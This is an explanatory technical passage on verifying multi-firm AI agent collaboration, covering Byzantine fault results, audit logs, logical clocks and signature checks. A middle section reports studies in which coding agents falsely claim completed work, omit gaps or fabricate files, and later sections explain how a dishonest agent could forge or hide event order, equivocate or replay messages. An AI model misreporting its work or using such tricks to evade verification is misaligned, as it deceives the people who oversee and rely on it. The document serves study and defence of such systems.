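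The firms can close this gap by taking away the agents' write access. Firm B's agent would submit the complete new file with its proposal, and the storage service would save exactly those bytes after approval. The agent would then have no way to make an undeclared change. This requires more trust in whoever runs the storage, which is a problem if that is Firm A.

### Which claims another party can check

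Some ways of checking a claim require more trust than others. Reading the file directly from storage requires the least. It shows what the file contains now, but not who changed it or what it contained earlier.

The value of recomputing a hash depends on where the copy came from. If Firm B supplies the copy, a matching hash shows only that the copy agrees with the claim, and the repository may contain something else.

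Rerunning a test requires the same version of the code and a similar environment, and some tests give different results from run to run. An agent can also draw a false conclusion from a true result. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, describe an agent that tested a rebuilt plugin with a simulated client. The plugin started in 19 milliseconds, and the agent assured the user that it would start normally. It hung in the real application, although rerunning the agent's test would have produced another pass.

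Independent witnesses can help verify events that leave no record to read and no computation to rerun, such as a server outage last Tuesday. The witnesses must have observed the event directly, because one that only repeats what Firm B's agent told it adds no evidence.

The method that requires the most trust is attested hardware, where a protected component confirms which software a machine is running. *PeerReview* (Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel, 2007) notes that this needs special hardware features, a trusted operating-system kernel and a system for certifying both hardware and software. Attestation could show that Firm B runs the agreed harness, but that harness can still pass on a model's false statement.

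For some claims, none of these methods works. If Firm B's agent says that its customers' private data triggers a bug, Firm A cannot check this without seeing the data. Haeberlen and colleagues give the similar example of a faulty weather station that reports a light breeze as a gale. Nobody can detect the error without other stations or a satellite image. Intentions are no easier to verify, because an agent that abandons its announced plan may have changed its mind. Effort is also hard to verify, because a log can show that a file entered the model's context but not how carefully the model considered it.

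### Snapshots with a liar present

Before a release, the two firms might want to confirm that no agent has unfinished edits. Asking the agents one at a time could miss work that passes between them during the check. The firms need a *global snapshot*, a consistent record of every participant's state and of all messages still in transit. A consistent snapshot, for example, never records a message as received unless it also records it as sent.

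In *Impossibility Results for Byzantine-Tolerant State Observation, Synchronization, and Graph Computation Problems*, Kshemkalyani and Misra (2025) prove that no fully distributed algorithm can guarantee such a snapshot in an asynchronous system with even one Byzantine process. They prove the same for nine other problems, including detecting deadlock and letting only one process use a resource at a time.

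The proof turns each problem into a question about whether one event happened before another, meaning that the first could have influenced the second. Let E be the true history of the system and F the history that an algorithm collects from the processes. For an event e\* at an honest process, a correct algorithm needs the following to hold for every event e:

e → e\* in E if and only if e → e\* in F,

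where the arrow means "happened before".

Now let e be an *internal* event, one that involves no message, such as saving a file locally. The system may contain no other event that corroborates it. A Byzantine process can leave e out of its report, so that the relation holds in E but not in F. It can also report an event that never took place, so that the relation holds in F but not in E. No algorithm can prevent either error.

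A process records its state for a snapshot as an internal event, and the observer must know that every process has done so. If Firm B's agent falsely claims to have recorded its state, the observer may accept an incomplete or inconsistent snapshot, which is a safety failure. If the agent conceals that it has recorded its state, the observer may wait forever, which is a liveness failure. Kshemkalyani and Misra extend the argument to any distributed problem in which one process must detect that the others have finished their local work.

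They acknowledge that some of these results may not be very surprising. The definition requires the snapshot to include the liar's true state, and exchanging messages cannot force the liar to reveal it. The theorem also does not conflict with PBFT, whose replicas do not need to know what each client has on its own disk.

The theorem assumes that the system is asynchronous and that processes can access only their own local variables. A known limit on delays would let the observer stop waiting for a silent agent, but an agent that answered on time could still lie. Dropping the second assumption helps more, because if the repository is on a server that Firm A can read, an edit to it is no longer internal to Firm B's agent. Kshemkalyani and Misra likewise conclude that Byzantine environments need approaches that are not fully distributed.

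The firms could also ask for a weaker guarantee. Barbaraci and Cachin argue that a definition of causal order in a Byzantine system has to rely on events at correct processes, since nobody can assume anything about the faulty ones. Similarly, the release check could guarantee that the files on the server match the record and that no honest agent has unfinished edits, without guaranteeing anything about a dishonest agent's private copy.

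### Proving a lie afterwards

Haeberlen and colleagues' system, PeerReview, gathers evidence of misbehaviour in systems whose machines have different owners. It works as follows:

1. Each participant logs its inputs and outputs, including every message it sends or receives. Each entry's hash covers the previous one, as in the coordinator logs that Firm B could check.
2. The sender attaches a signed hash of its newest log entry to each message, and the recipient returns one with its acknowledgement. Each then has proof that the other logged the message.
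3. Participants forward these signed hashes to the sender's *witnesses*, which are other participants assigned to check it. The witnesses request the log and confirm that all the hashes belong to a single chain.
4. Each witness starts a reference copy of the participant's software from a saved state, feeds it the logged inputs, and compares its outputs with the logged ones.
5. If they differ, the log and the signed hashes form evidence that anyone can check.

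Step 3 is necessary because some lies look correct to each recipient. In Haeberlen and colleagues' toy example, a server has 10 units of a resource to lend. If it grants 8 units to one client while another holds 5, each client sees a proper reply, and the fault is visible only when the two replies are compared. Without the check for a single chain, the server could hide this by keeping a separate log for each client.

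PeerReview *exposes* a participant when there is proof against it, but only *suspects* one that fails to respond, because the network may be at fault. A suspected participant can clear itself by answering. The others can refuse to deal with it until it does, which would put some pressure on an agent that feigned a crash but would not prove that the agent lied.

The system guarantees detection only if every faulty participant has at least one correct witness. With 100 participants, at most 10 of them faulty, each participant needs 10 witnesses for this guarantee. Four are enough, by Haeberlen and colleagues' formula, if the designers accept a 1% chance that some participant has only faulty witnesses. In a session with two firms, Firm A would be Firm B's only witness and would need access to much of Firm B's log, possibly including private code and prompts.

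The replay in step 4 requires deterministic software, as replication does. If Firm A reran Firm B's language model and got a different answer, PeerReview would expose an honest participant as faulty. The firms can apply the same remedy here by replaying only the harness and treating the model's answers as logged inputs. Haeberlen and colleagues make a similar division between a state machine that witnesses check and an application that they do not check.

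Replay could then show that Firm B's harness had reported a wrong hash or left out a failed test, but not that the model had produced the logged answer. Firm B could write an answer itself and log it as the model's, just as the weather station could log a false wind speed.

A complete log cannot prove a violation of a rule that the protocol doesn't contain. Haeberlen and colleagues describe a storage service where users choose how much space to contribute. If users may choose zero, PeerReview cannot expose freeloaders, but if the protocol sets a minimum, it can expose anyone who refuses to store that much. MPAC would likewise need an explicit rule that commits stay within their declared scope before a log could prove a breach. The log would also omit edits made outside the protocol, unless the storage server kept a log too.

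Haeberlen and colleagues say that accountability is not enough on its own where a fault can do permanent damage, such as deleting every copy of a file.

### How often agents misreport their work

Agents also misreport their work without being told to. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models to review collections of files, such as the code of a payments service before release. The files fitted within every model's context window, and nothing blocked the task. A file counted as touched if the agent's tools returned at least one line unique to that file.

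Even by this lenient standard, agents left at least one file untouched in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In those runs, agents claimed a complete review in 52.8% of their reports, did not mention the gap in 27.5%, and admitted it in 19.6%. The combined rate of false claims and omissions ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna.

Smyth and colleagues also planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of them, compared with 32.4% for agents that touched every file. Agents reported a defect 83.2% of the time when all the evidence for it had entered their context, and 1.8% of the time otherwise. Firm A could use this method to test whether Firm B's agent reads what it agrees to review. If the agent found a planted defect, that would be good evidence of reading, but missing one would prove little, because agents overlook about one in six defects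 they have read.

The high rates partly reflect the design of the test. It had only five scenarios, and Smyth and colleagues chose large collections because smaller ones did not reliably produce false claims. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) gave agents small repositories with a shortcut that looked like a finished job. In 12 runs, most of the 14 configurations never reported success after taking the shortcut. Agents may therefore be more likely to overclaim when finishing the job takes a lot of work.

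Agents' reports from everyday programming fall between these results. Yang and colleagues checked 435 of them against records of the work and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.24%. They also classified 339 claims from a separate set of cases, in which a user had objected and the agent had then admitted the problem, and found that 69.3% overstated what the agent had achieved.

Many false claims came from agents that had done real work. One agent merged changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result and reported that it was done, but it had pushed to the wrong repository. Another reported that a fix was live and healthy when the healthy service was still running the old version. Firm B's harness could help prevent the second kind of mistake by attaching the hash of the tested version to every test result.

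In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined 20,574 real sessions and found 16,118 episodes in which a developer corrected or objected to something an agent had done. Inaccurate self-reporting occurred in 22.58% of these episodes, and its share grew while the overall rate of episodes fell. They could not count false reports that developers believed.

False reports may be less common when someone else can check the state. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) compared customer-service agents' closing messages with the state of the database. The agents falsely claimed success in 45% of failed airline tasks and 47% of failed retail tasks, but in only 3% of failed telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could also check the state. Advani does not conclude that checking caused the difference, because telecom was the only setting of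 this kind.

Having another model read the transcript is a less reliable check. None of the model judges Advani tested on these conversations scored above 0.65 at separating false successes from real ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. One reason was that confident closing messages misled them. Yang and colleagues did better with a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, by instructing it to compare each claim with the work records. Their detector caught 87% of the false claims, and 91% of the claims it flagged were false. Firm A could use such a detector only if Firm B shared its agent's records.

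These studies of ordinary work measure false statements, not intent. Smyth and colleagues define overclaiming as a report contradicted by the agent's own records, whatever the reason. They suggest that training may reward reports that look successful, since a grader who sees only the report cannot tell whether the agent did the work. OpenAI has tried to correct this by rewarding models that admit failure on impossible tasks. The GPT-5.6 models came out after that change, yet 93.6% of their incomplete reviews were misleading.

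Experiments that block a task or change the incentives provide better evidence that agents' false reports are more than errors. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) used 200 tasks with broken tools or impossible instructions. Agents guessed at results and sometimes fabricated files. Explicit instructions not to deceive substantially reduced this behaviour but did not eliminate it, which suggests the agents were not simply misreading the situation.

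*DecepEval* (2026) found more deception when conditions encouraged it than when they were neutral, in all three types of task it tested. Honest mistakes should not become more common because an agent has something to gain. In one case, an agent sought an immediate benefit by citing an authorisation without disclosing that the authorisation was no longer valid. But these tests were designed to provoke deception, so they do not show how much everyday misreporting has the same cause.

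A model may deceive without its owner wanting it to. Firm A can't infer Firm B's intent from errors that favour Firm B, because an overclaiming model makes its owner's work look better whether or not the owner intended it. Firm B's harness is more informative. If Firm B agreed to take test results directly from the tool log, and a replay shows that its harness let the model write them instead, Firm B broke the agreement whether or not the model meant to deceive anyone.

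## How a participant can forge or hide the order of events

An agent can describe every file correctly and still lie about when it learned something. Suppose Firm A's agent commits a change to the login code, with a note that the old login function no longer rejects expired tokens. Firm B's agent then commits an edit that calls the old function, and an intruder gets into a customer's account. Firm A says Firm B's agent had read the note. Firm B says the agents were working at the same time, so its agent could not have known. The files are the same in both accounts, so the firms need evidence of whether Firm B's agent read the note before committing its edit.

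The time on each machine is weak evidence, because clocks drift and Firm B sets its own. Protocol designers instead use a relation that Lamport defined in 1978. Event a *happened before* event b, written a → b, if at least one of these conditions holds:

- One process performed a and later performed b.
- Event a is the sending of a message and b is its receipt.
- For some event c, a → c and c → b.

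Two events are *concurrent* if neither happened before the other. The relation a → b means only that a could have influenced b, and b might have been the same without a.

### Lamport clocks and vector clocks

A *Lamport clock* is a single counter at each process. The process adds 1 to the counter for each local event and each message it sends, and stamps the event or message with the result. When a message arrives with stamp t, the process sets its counter to max(counter, t) + 1.

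A *vector clock* is a list with one counter for every process in the system. A process adds 1 to its own counter at each event and attaches the whole list to every message it sends. When it receives a message, it compares the attached list with its own, keeps the larger value in each position, and then adds 1 to its own counter.

Suppose Firm C's agent joins the session and the three agents send messages to each other directly. All counters start at zero.

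| Event | Lamport stamp | Vector stamp (A, B, C) |
|---|---|---|
| Firm A's agent sends a commit to Firm B's agent | 1 | (1, 0, 0) |
| Firm C's agent saves a local edit | 1 | (0, 0, 1) |
| Firm B's agent receives the commit | 2 | (1, 1, 0) |
| Firm B's agent sends an objection to Firm C's agent | 3 | (1, 2, 0) |
| Firm C's agent receives the objection | 4 | (1, 2, 2) |

Lamport stamps always rise along a chain of influence, as they do here from the commit to the receipt of the objection. But an event with a smaller stamp did not necessarily influence one with a larger stamp. Firm C's local edit has stamp 1 and Firm B's objection has stamp 3, although Firm B's agent had heard nothing from Firm C's. The stamps can only rule out influence, since an event cannot have influenced another with an equal or smaller stamp.

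Vector stamps also show whether one event could have influenced another. One vector is smaller than another if none of its entries is larger and at least one is smaller. The commit's (1, 0, 0) is smaller than the objection's (1, 2, 0), so the commit happened before the objection. Firm C's (0, 0, 1) is neither smaller nor larger than (1, 2, 0), so Firm C's event and the objection are concurrent. In their background section, Barbaraci and Cachin write that one event happened before another if and only if its logical clock is smaller, which is true of vector clocks but not of Lamport clocks.

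### What false stamps can gain

Both clocks rely on each process to report its own past, so a process can deny a causal relationship that exists or forge one that does not. *Preventing Denial and Forgery of Causal Relationships in Distributed Systems* (Reiter and Gong, 1993) distinguishes these two abuses.

A participant can easily hide that it read a message when events are ordered by a Lamport clock. Suppose Firm B's counter is at 4 when Firm A's commit arrives with stamp 7. Under the rules, the receipt gets stamp 8 and Firm B's next edit gets stamp 9. If Firm B's agent reads the commit but doesn't update its counter, it can stamp the edit 5. Because an event should always have a higher stamp than anything that influenced it, the 5 seems to prove that the commit had no effect on the edit. With a vector clock, the agent would leave Firm A's entry at its old value, and the two events would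 look concurrent. Firm B can then claim it hadn't seen the note about expired tokens. If the commit contained a fix, Firm B could also submit a copy and claim to have found it independently.

Firm B's agent can forge a dependency by raising Firm A's entry to cover a message the agent has not received. Firm B could then claim that its edit followed Firm A's approval, or that its agent had considered a security notice that arrived an hour after the edit.

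False dependencies also disrupt systems that deliver messages in causal order. *Byzantine-tolerant detection of causality* (Misra and Kshemkalyani, 2025) explains that a recipient may wait forever for a predecessor that the sender invented. If the sender hides a real predecessor, the recipient may process the later message too soon.

Firm B's agent can also stamp a message 1,000,000. Every honest agent that receives it must raise its counter to at least 1,000,001, and its later messages spread the jump to other agents. If the session resolves conflicts in favour of the higher stamp, Firm B's edit overrides every edit from an agent whose counter has not yet jumped. The jump also leaves 999,992 unused stamps between Firm A's commit at 7 and Firm B's message. Firm B can later use one of them on a supposedly forgotten message, which will appear to fall between the commit and everything that followed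 the jump. A stamp near the largest number the software can store may cause the counters to overflow.

Vector clocks are vulnerable to equivocation too. *Byzantine Eventual Consistency and the Fundamental Limits of Peer-to-Peer Databases* (Kleppmann and Howard, 2020) gives an example with three replicas, p, q and r, whose vectors count the messages seen from each replica. The faulty replica q sends one message to p and a different one to r, both stamped (0, 1, 0). When p and r compare vectors to check for missing messages, the vectors match, so p and r wrongly treat their histories as identical and do not exchange the two messages.

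If q is Firm B's agent, it could promise Firm A that it will stop using the old login function and tell Firm C that it will keep using it. In a dispute, Firm B could cite whichever message suited it, and each honest agent would truthfully report having seen only one of the two messages.

### A single order and signed events

An honest coordinator, like the one MPAC assumes, can prevent several of these attacks by numbering messages as they arrive. It can ignore a stamp of 1,000,000, and it sends all participants the same version of each message. (A dishonest coordinator could choose the order to suit itself.)

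These numbers show when a message reached the coordinator, but not what its sender knew when sending it. If Firm A's commit is number 40 and Firm B's edit is number 41, Firm B's agent may have written the edit before receiving the commit.

CHAP weakens this excuse by requiring every message to carry the hash of the log's newest entry. To submit its edit, Firm B's agent would have to name an entry that covers commit 40. Firm B could still say that its agent never opened the commit, but not that the entry was unavailable when the agent submitted the edit. MPAC's "before" hash has the same effect for a single file.

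Signed messages help when the agents do not trust a coordinator. If Firm B's agent signed its edit with stamp 5, Firm B cannot later change the stamp to 9. Two different signed messages with the stamp (0, 1, 0) prove equivocation to anyone who obtains both. But an agent can also sign a false stamp, so signatures alone do not reveal a hidden dependency.

### Events that name their predecessors

Kleppmann and Howard replace counters with hashes. Each message contains a value, the hashes of its immediate predecessors, and a signature over both. An honest agent includes the hashes of all its *heads*, the messages it has whose hashes are not yet included in any other message. The links cannot form a loop, because a sender needs the hash of an earlier message before it can create a later one.

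When two agents connect, they compare histories as follows:

1. They send each other the hashes of their heads.
2. Each asks for any message whose hash it does not recognise.
3. If a message they receive names another unknown hash, they ask for that one as well.
4. When no hashes are missing, they deliver the new messages with every predecessor before its successors.

This exposes q's equivocation, because its two messages have different hashes. When replicas p and r discover that their heads differ, they exchange the messages, so each ends up with both versions. Participants can no longer inflate their stamps, because there are no counters. If Firm B's agent invents a predecessor, honest agents will ask for it, fail to get it, and never deliver the message that names it.

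Kleppmann and Howard prove that this works with any number of faulty replicas, as long as the honest ones can reach each other without going through a faulty one. However, it works only for operations that replicas can safely carry out independently and merge later. For example, replicas can merge two comments on the same file in either order, but they cannot merge two exclusive claims to the file because, although each is valid alone, together they break the rule that a file has one owner.

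The proof considers two honest replicas whose messages to each other are badly delayed, while all the other replicas are faulty. Each honest replica must be able to proceed when one other replica is unreachable, so each eventually accepts a claim without learning of the claim the other has accepted. When communication recovers, both claims are already in place. For exclusive claims, the firms would therefore need either a coordinator or a consensus protocol that assumes a limit on faults.

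Hash references are also limited evidence of what an agent knew. If Firm B's edit includes the hash of Firm A's commit, Firm B's agent had access to that hash, but it may have copied it from another message without fetching the commit. Even if the agent had the full text, the reference would not show that it read the note. Nor does a missing reference show that the agent was unaware of the commit, because it can read the commit and leave out the hash.

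Chaining an agent's entire history does not fix this. Misra and Kshemkalyani consider a scheme in which every event updates a running hash. Let s₀ be Firm B's hash before the dispute, c Firm A's commit, h the hash of Firm A's history that arrives with it, and e Firm B's edit. If the agent reads the commit and then writes the edit, its true history is

s₁ = H(s₀, h, c), s₂ = H(s₁, e).

The agent can instead report that it wrote the edit first:

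s₁′ = H(s₀, e), s₂′ = H(s₁′, h, c).

Both chains are valid. A hash chain stops Firm B from changing its account later, but it does not ensure that the first version was true. If more than half of the processes are honest, they can expose invented messages by comparing their accounts, but a dishonest process can still hide that it received a message.

### When nobody can detect the order

These weaknesses follow from a more general result by Misra and Kshemkalyani. They prove that in an asynchronous system with even one Byzantine process, no algorithm can guarantee that an honest process correctly determines, for every event, whether it happened before some event of its own. An algorithm can produce a *false negative*, missing a real dependency, or a *false positive*, reporting a dependency that does not exist.

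In the two-firm dispute, Firm A's agent sends a commit to Firm B's agent, and Firm B's agent sends an edit to Firm C's agent. In one possible history, Firm B's agent received the commit before sending the edit, so the commit happened before the edit. In the other, it sent the edit first. Firms A and C sent and received the same messages in both histories, so only Firm B's agent knows the order of its own two events, and it can report either order. Because message delays have no limit, Firm A cannot infer from when it sent the commit that the commit arrived before the edit was sent.

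The possible errors depend on how the processes communicate.

| Communication | Without cryptography | With cryptography |
|---|---|---|
| To one recipient | False positives and false negatives | False negatives only |
| To a chosen group | False positives and false negatives | False negatives only |
| To everyone, by reliable broadcast | False negatives only | False negatives only |

Reliable broadcast rules out false positives because every honest process eventually receives every genuine message. If Firm B's agent claims to depend on a message that the others never receive, they ignore the claim. This requires n > 3t, where n is the total number of processes and t is the number of Byzantine ones. Senders can broadcast private messages in encrypted form, so outsiders can confirm that a message exists without reading it. However, outsiders cannot tell whether the message is meaningful, so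 a participant can still claim a false dependency on a meaningless one.

False negatives remain in every case because a process can leave out messages it has received. Two dishonest agents can also communicate outside the protocol. If a Firm C employee phones Firm B and reads out the commit, Firm C has influenced Firm B's edit without leaving any trace in the session.

Even if Firm A knew that Firm B's agent was dishonest, that would not settle the dispute, because Firm A still would not know whether the agent had read this particular commit in time. Misra and Kshemkalyani imagine an oracle that tells every process which others are Byzantine. The processes could then solve consensus, but they still could not recover the true order of events. When processes can only crash, they report their histories truthfully, so the others can detect causality even though they cannot guarantee consensus.

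Misra and Kshemkalyani also define a weaker relation that counts only chains of influence through honest processes. An algorithm can detect these chains because every process along them passes on its history faithfully. But nobody can tell which processes are honest, and the two researchers call the practical use of this result questionable. The weaker relation would not help with the commit, because the chain runs through Firm B's agent.

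Misra and Kshemkalyani (2023) show in *Detecting Causality in the Presence of Byzantine Processes* that causal order can be detected in synchronous systems if each process is replaced with a group of 3t + 1 replicas, of which at most t are faulty. All honest replicas in a group handle the same messages in the same order. A recipient accepts a message only after t + 1 replicas have sent identical copies, including the attached history, so at least one copy comes from an honest replica. With three agents and t = 1, the system has 12 replicas and tolerates one faulty replica in each group.

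If one of Firm B's four replicas hides that it received the commit, the other three outvote it. But if Firm B runs all four, it can make them all hide this, so the method does not protect against a dishonest owner. As with PBFT, the replicas would also have to treat the language model's answers as recorded inputs.

### Front-running

A hidden dependency can cause harm immediately, before anyone disputes it. Barbaraci and Cachin describe such an attack, called *front-running*, in a system of four processes where one is Byzantine and the attacker also controls message delays. An honest process broadcasts a message m. The Byzantine process learns the content of m from the first network message it receives, then broadcasts its own message m′ and lists no dependencies. By delaying m, the attacker makes two honest processes deliver m′ first.

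Their example is a registry that gives each name to one owner. Suppose Firm A's agent asks to register a new package name, and Firm B's replica reads the request and submits its own for the same name. Some replicas see Firm B's request first and can't tell that it was prompted by Firm A's.

Auvolat and colleagues' earlier definition of causal order does not count this as a violation. It preserves the order of each sender's messages and puts any message that an honest process delivers before that process's later broadcasts. It does not cover influence that passes through a dishonest process.

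Barbaraci and Cachin avoid asking what the dishonest process knew. Every message gets a *label*, which identifies it without revealing its content. An honest process *acknowledges* a label when it first sees it, and *schedules* the label once enough processes have confirmed it. For messages from different senders, the first precedes the second if

more than (n − f)/2 honest processes had scheduled the first label before any honest process acknowledged the second.

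Messages from one sender keep the order of that sender's sequence numbers, and the relation also extends along chains.

The definition works together with a requirement that nobody except an honest sender may learn anything about its message until more than (n − f)/2 honest processes have scheduled the message's label. Firm B's replica can't read Firm A's request before that point, so it can't write a response to it any earlier. The other replicas therefore first see Firm B's label after they have fixed the place of Firm A's, and the definition puts Firm A's request first whether or not Firm B admits that it was responding.

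### Hiding content until its place is fixed

The protocol needs n > 3f. Suppose Firms A, B, C and D run one replica each and at most one is faulty. A request from Firm A then goes through five rounds:

1. **Send.** Firm A's replica encrypts the request so that any two replicas can decrypt it together but none can do so alone. It sends the encrypted request and the information for its label to all replicas.
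2. **Echo.** Each replica checks that the encryption is valid, then sends an echo to all the others. It attaches a vector that counts the labels it has scheduled from each sender.
3. **Ready.** After accepting three echoes, a replica sends a ready message with the largest value from their vectors in each position. A replica that has missed some echoes can also do this after accepting two ready messages.
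4. **Schedule.** After three ready messages, a replica adds the label to its queue, updates its own vector and informs the others.
5. **Reconstruct.** After three schedule messages, a replica releases its part of the decryption. Two valid parts reveal the request, and each replica delivers requests in the order of its queue.

A replica accepts an echo or ready message only after it has scheduled at least as many labels from each sender as the attached vector lists. It drops this check for a label once it has sent its own ready message. If Firm B's replica attaches an inflated vector to its echo, the other replicas set the echo aside, and the main effect is that Firm B loses its own vote.

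A participant cannot hide the order by leaving out a dependency either. Suppose two of the three honest replicas had scheduled Firm A's label before any honest replica saw Firm B's. At least two of the three echoes for Firm B's label also come from honest replicas. There are only three honest replicas, so at least one is in both pairs, and its vector includes Firm A's label. The others then wait until they have scheduled Firm A's request before they send a ready message for Firm B's.

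The first replica to release its part of the decryption has received three schedule messages, at least two of them from honest replicas. So more than (n − f)/2 = 1.5 honest replicas have scheduled the label before anyone can read the request, which satisfies the secrecy requirement.

For four replicas, these rounds take 51 messages, not counting those that replicas send to themselves. An edit under PBFT takes 24. PBFT also puts all requests in one order, which this protocol deliberately avoids. Barbaraci and Cachin designed it for services where most requests are unrelated and can proceed in parallel. If two firms independently ask for the same package name at the same moment, the registry still needs consensus to choose between them.

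The protocol hides the content of Firm A's message but not that Firm A sent one. It also cannot hide a plan that leaks by email. It may put one message before another even if the second sender never read the first, because its definition of "before", like Lamport's, is based on possible influence.

The same mechanism could give an honest firm evidence that it did not know about another firm's action, which hash links cannot provide. Suppose the replicas sign their echoes, and three echoes for Firm B's edit have vectors that do not include Firm A's commit. At least two of these come from honest replicas that had not yet scheduled the commit. At most one other honest replica could have scheduled it when the first of the two received Firm B's label, so the commit was still secret. The label also fixes the content of the edit, so Firm B's agent could not have learned about the commit through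 the protocol before writing the edit.

Two firms with one coordinator could use a simpler version. Firm B's agent sends the coordinator a hash of its request combined with random data, which stops anyone from guessing the request by hashing likely candidates. The coordinator returns a signed receipt with a number, and the agent then reveals the request and the random data. Even a coordinator run by Firm A cannot copy the request before giving the hash its number. However, a dishonest sender can refuse to reveal anything, a weakness that Barbaraci and Cachin note in such schemes generally. Their protocol avoids this because the replicas can decrypt the request without the sender.

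### What a language model has taken into account

The information a message carries about its past is often called its *causal context*. Under the happened-before relation, everything an ordinary program received before sending a message may have influenced that message. Applied to a language-model agent, this rule can include messages that never entered the model's input and omit material that did.

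Suppose Firm B's harness starts a model call at 10:00, receives Firm A's commit at 10:01, and gets the finished edit from the model at 10:02. Under Lamport's rules, the commit happened before the edit was sent, because the harness received the commit first. But the commit was not in the context window, the text available to the model for that call. A vector stamp would suggest that the agent could have taken the commit's note about expired tokens into account, even though the model could not.

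The harness can be more precise because it assembles the context for each call. It can log the hash of every message it includes and attach those hashes to the resulting edit. It would also need to track indirect sources. Long-running agents often replace old messages with a summary to save space. If the summary mentions expired tokens, the commit can still influence the model after its original text is gone. The harness can attach references to each summary, and to each note the agent saves for later, listing everything that went into it. Files need similar treatment, because the agent may learn of Firm A's change by reading the login file without opening the commit message.

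Such a log records what entered the context window, but not what influenced the output. Smyth and colleagues' agents overlooked some planted defects even when all the evidence was in their context. If asked whether it used the note, the model may give a wrong answer.

Firm B could test for influence by running the same model many times with and without the commit in its context. If the model avoided the old login function in 90% of runs with the commit and 20% without it, the commit affects how the model handles this task. That would not show whether the commit affected the original run. The test also needs the same model version and the original context, both of which Firm B controls.

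Similar output is weak evidence of copying. If both firms use the same model, their agents may write nearly identical fixes without communicating, just as models often make the same mistakes. Firm B's claim that it found the fix independently is therefore more plausible, and harder to disprove, than it would be if two human programmers had written the fixes.

For a contract, the firms could avoid the question of influence. Contracts often treat a letter as received once it reaches the right address, even if no one opens it. The two firms could agree to treat a firm as knowing about a message once its harness has signed an acknowledgement, and to require each harness to put unread warnings about a file into the model's context before the model edits that file. Firm B could still delay an acknowledgement and blame the network. The firms can limit this by having the coordinator reject a firm's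 edit until that firm has acknowledged all earlier messages about the same file. Firm B would then be responsible for the warning even if its model ignored it.

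## What a verified signature proves

Many of the remedies so far, including signed receipts, log heads and acknowledgements, rely on digital signatures. Firm B's harness computes a signature from the message and a private key that only Firm B should hold. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the private key signed exactly those bytes. Attackers rarely break the mathematics and more often exploit a recipient who skips a check or infers too much from a valid signature.

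### Checking one signed commit

Suppose the two firms add message signatures to MPAC themselves, and Firm B's agent commits the edit that changes the login file from 7c20 to b6d8. The message names its sender, recipient, session, epoch and time, and has a unique ID. Firm B's harness signs all these fields together with the commit. The recipient then makes six checks:

1. Fix the exact bytes. Two programs can write the same JSON message with its fields in a different order, which would change the signature. Both sides therefore convert the message to a *canonical form*. The JSON Canonicalization Scheme (RFC 8785) sorts the fields, writes numbers in one standard way and removes unneeded spaces. If the recipient checks one reading of the message and acts on another, an attacker can insert a second "after" hash in transit. The checking program might keep the first value and find a valid signature,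 while the program that records the commit takes the second.
2. Find the key. The recipient looks up Firm B's key in its own records and confirms that the key was active at the time. If it used a key enclosed in the message instead, an attacker could sign anything with a key of their own and enclose that.
3. Check the algorithm and the signature. The recipient decides which algorithm goes with the key. Some older libraries for signed web tokens let the token choose and accepted "none" as an answer, so anyone could forge one.
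4. Check the recipient, session and epoch. Otherwise, an attacker could take a genuine commit from a test session and submit it to the real one, or submit a delayed commit from epoch 4 in epoch 5.
5. Check freshness. The recipient rejects a message that is too old or whose ID it has already accepted. Suppose the firms find a flaw in b6d8 and restore 7c20. Without this check, an attacker could resend Firm B's old commit, and its "before" hash would match again.
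6. Check authority. Firm B's key may be good for commits but not for settling disputes. Without this check, Firm B's agent could sign a resolution in its own favour.

*Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (Fernandez, 2026) tested a verifier that performed only half of step 5. It rejected anything more than 300 seconds old but kept no list of used IDs. When one signed record was submitted 1,000 times, the verifier accepted it every time. With a list of used IDs, it accepted only the first submission.

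The age limit keeps that list short. With MPAC's recommended window of five minutes, a coordinator can delete an ID after ten minutes, because by then even a message stamped five minutes ahead of the coordinator's clock is too old.

The order of the checks can also matter. In Shahid and colleagues' sample procedure for CHAP, the coordinator checks authority and replay before it verifies the signature. This is safe if the coordinator changes no stored state until every check has passed. But if it marks an ID as used before verifying the signature, an attacker who intercepts Firm B's commit can send a forged copy with the same ID first. The forgery fails, but the coordinator then rejects the genuine commit as a duplicate. Fernandez's verifier avoids this by storing an ID only when it accepts the record.

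Two copies that arrive at the same instant are another risk, because two parts of the program might each find the ID unused. Fernandez prevents this with a lock, but the test of the lock used 800 records with different IDs, so the verifier never received a duplicate.

Stolen keys complicate step 2. Fernandez's verifier accepts records dated before a key was revoked and rejects later ones, but a thief can backdate a new one. The 300-second limit catches this when a record first arrives. A judge who sees the record a year later needs independent evidence of when it existed, such as a log head that the firms deposited with an outside service.

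### Authenticating a connection or a message

Logging in does not replace these checks. When Firm B's agent connects to the coordinator over TLS, the protocol that secures web traffic, shared secret keys stop outsiders from altering messages on the way. But the coordinator also holds these keys and could have produced the whole transcript itself, so they prove nothing to a third party. PBFT's message authentication codes have the same limitation.

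An access token has a similar weakness, since anyone with a copy can use it, including the coordinator that received it. Only a signature on the message itself gives Firm A evidence it can show a third party years later.

Agent Community's *PKA Endpoint Proof* describes a login in which a client sends a server a random challenge and the server returns a signature made with its key. The client rejects the reply if the challenge, key ID or algorithm is wrong, or if the dates fall outside its limits. A valid reply proves that the server holds the key at the time of the exchange, but the signature does not cover anything the agent says afterwards. Agent Community notes that the basic version also does not show that the server has agreed to act as the agent for the domain in question, and provides an extension for that.

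MPAC's security profiles mostly cover login. The open profile lets an agent join as Firm B without evidence, while the other two check a credential at login. Even in the verified profile, where the coordinator learns who joined, Firm A gets no lasting proof of who sent each later message.

This falls short of one of Qian and colleagues' aims for the protocol, which is that each principal can independently verify what happened and who decided it. If the log shows that Firm B accepted a conflict report, the evidence that it did so is the word of Firm A's coordinator.

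The lack of message signatures also limits MPAC's replay protection. The coordinator rejects repeated IDs and old timestamps, but anyone who can rewrite those two fields can pass off an old message as new. TLS prevents this on the network, though not on the coordinator's own machine.

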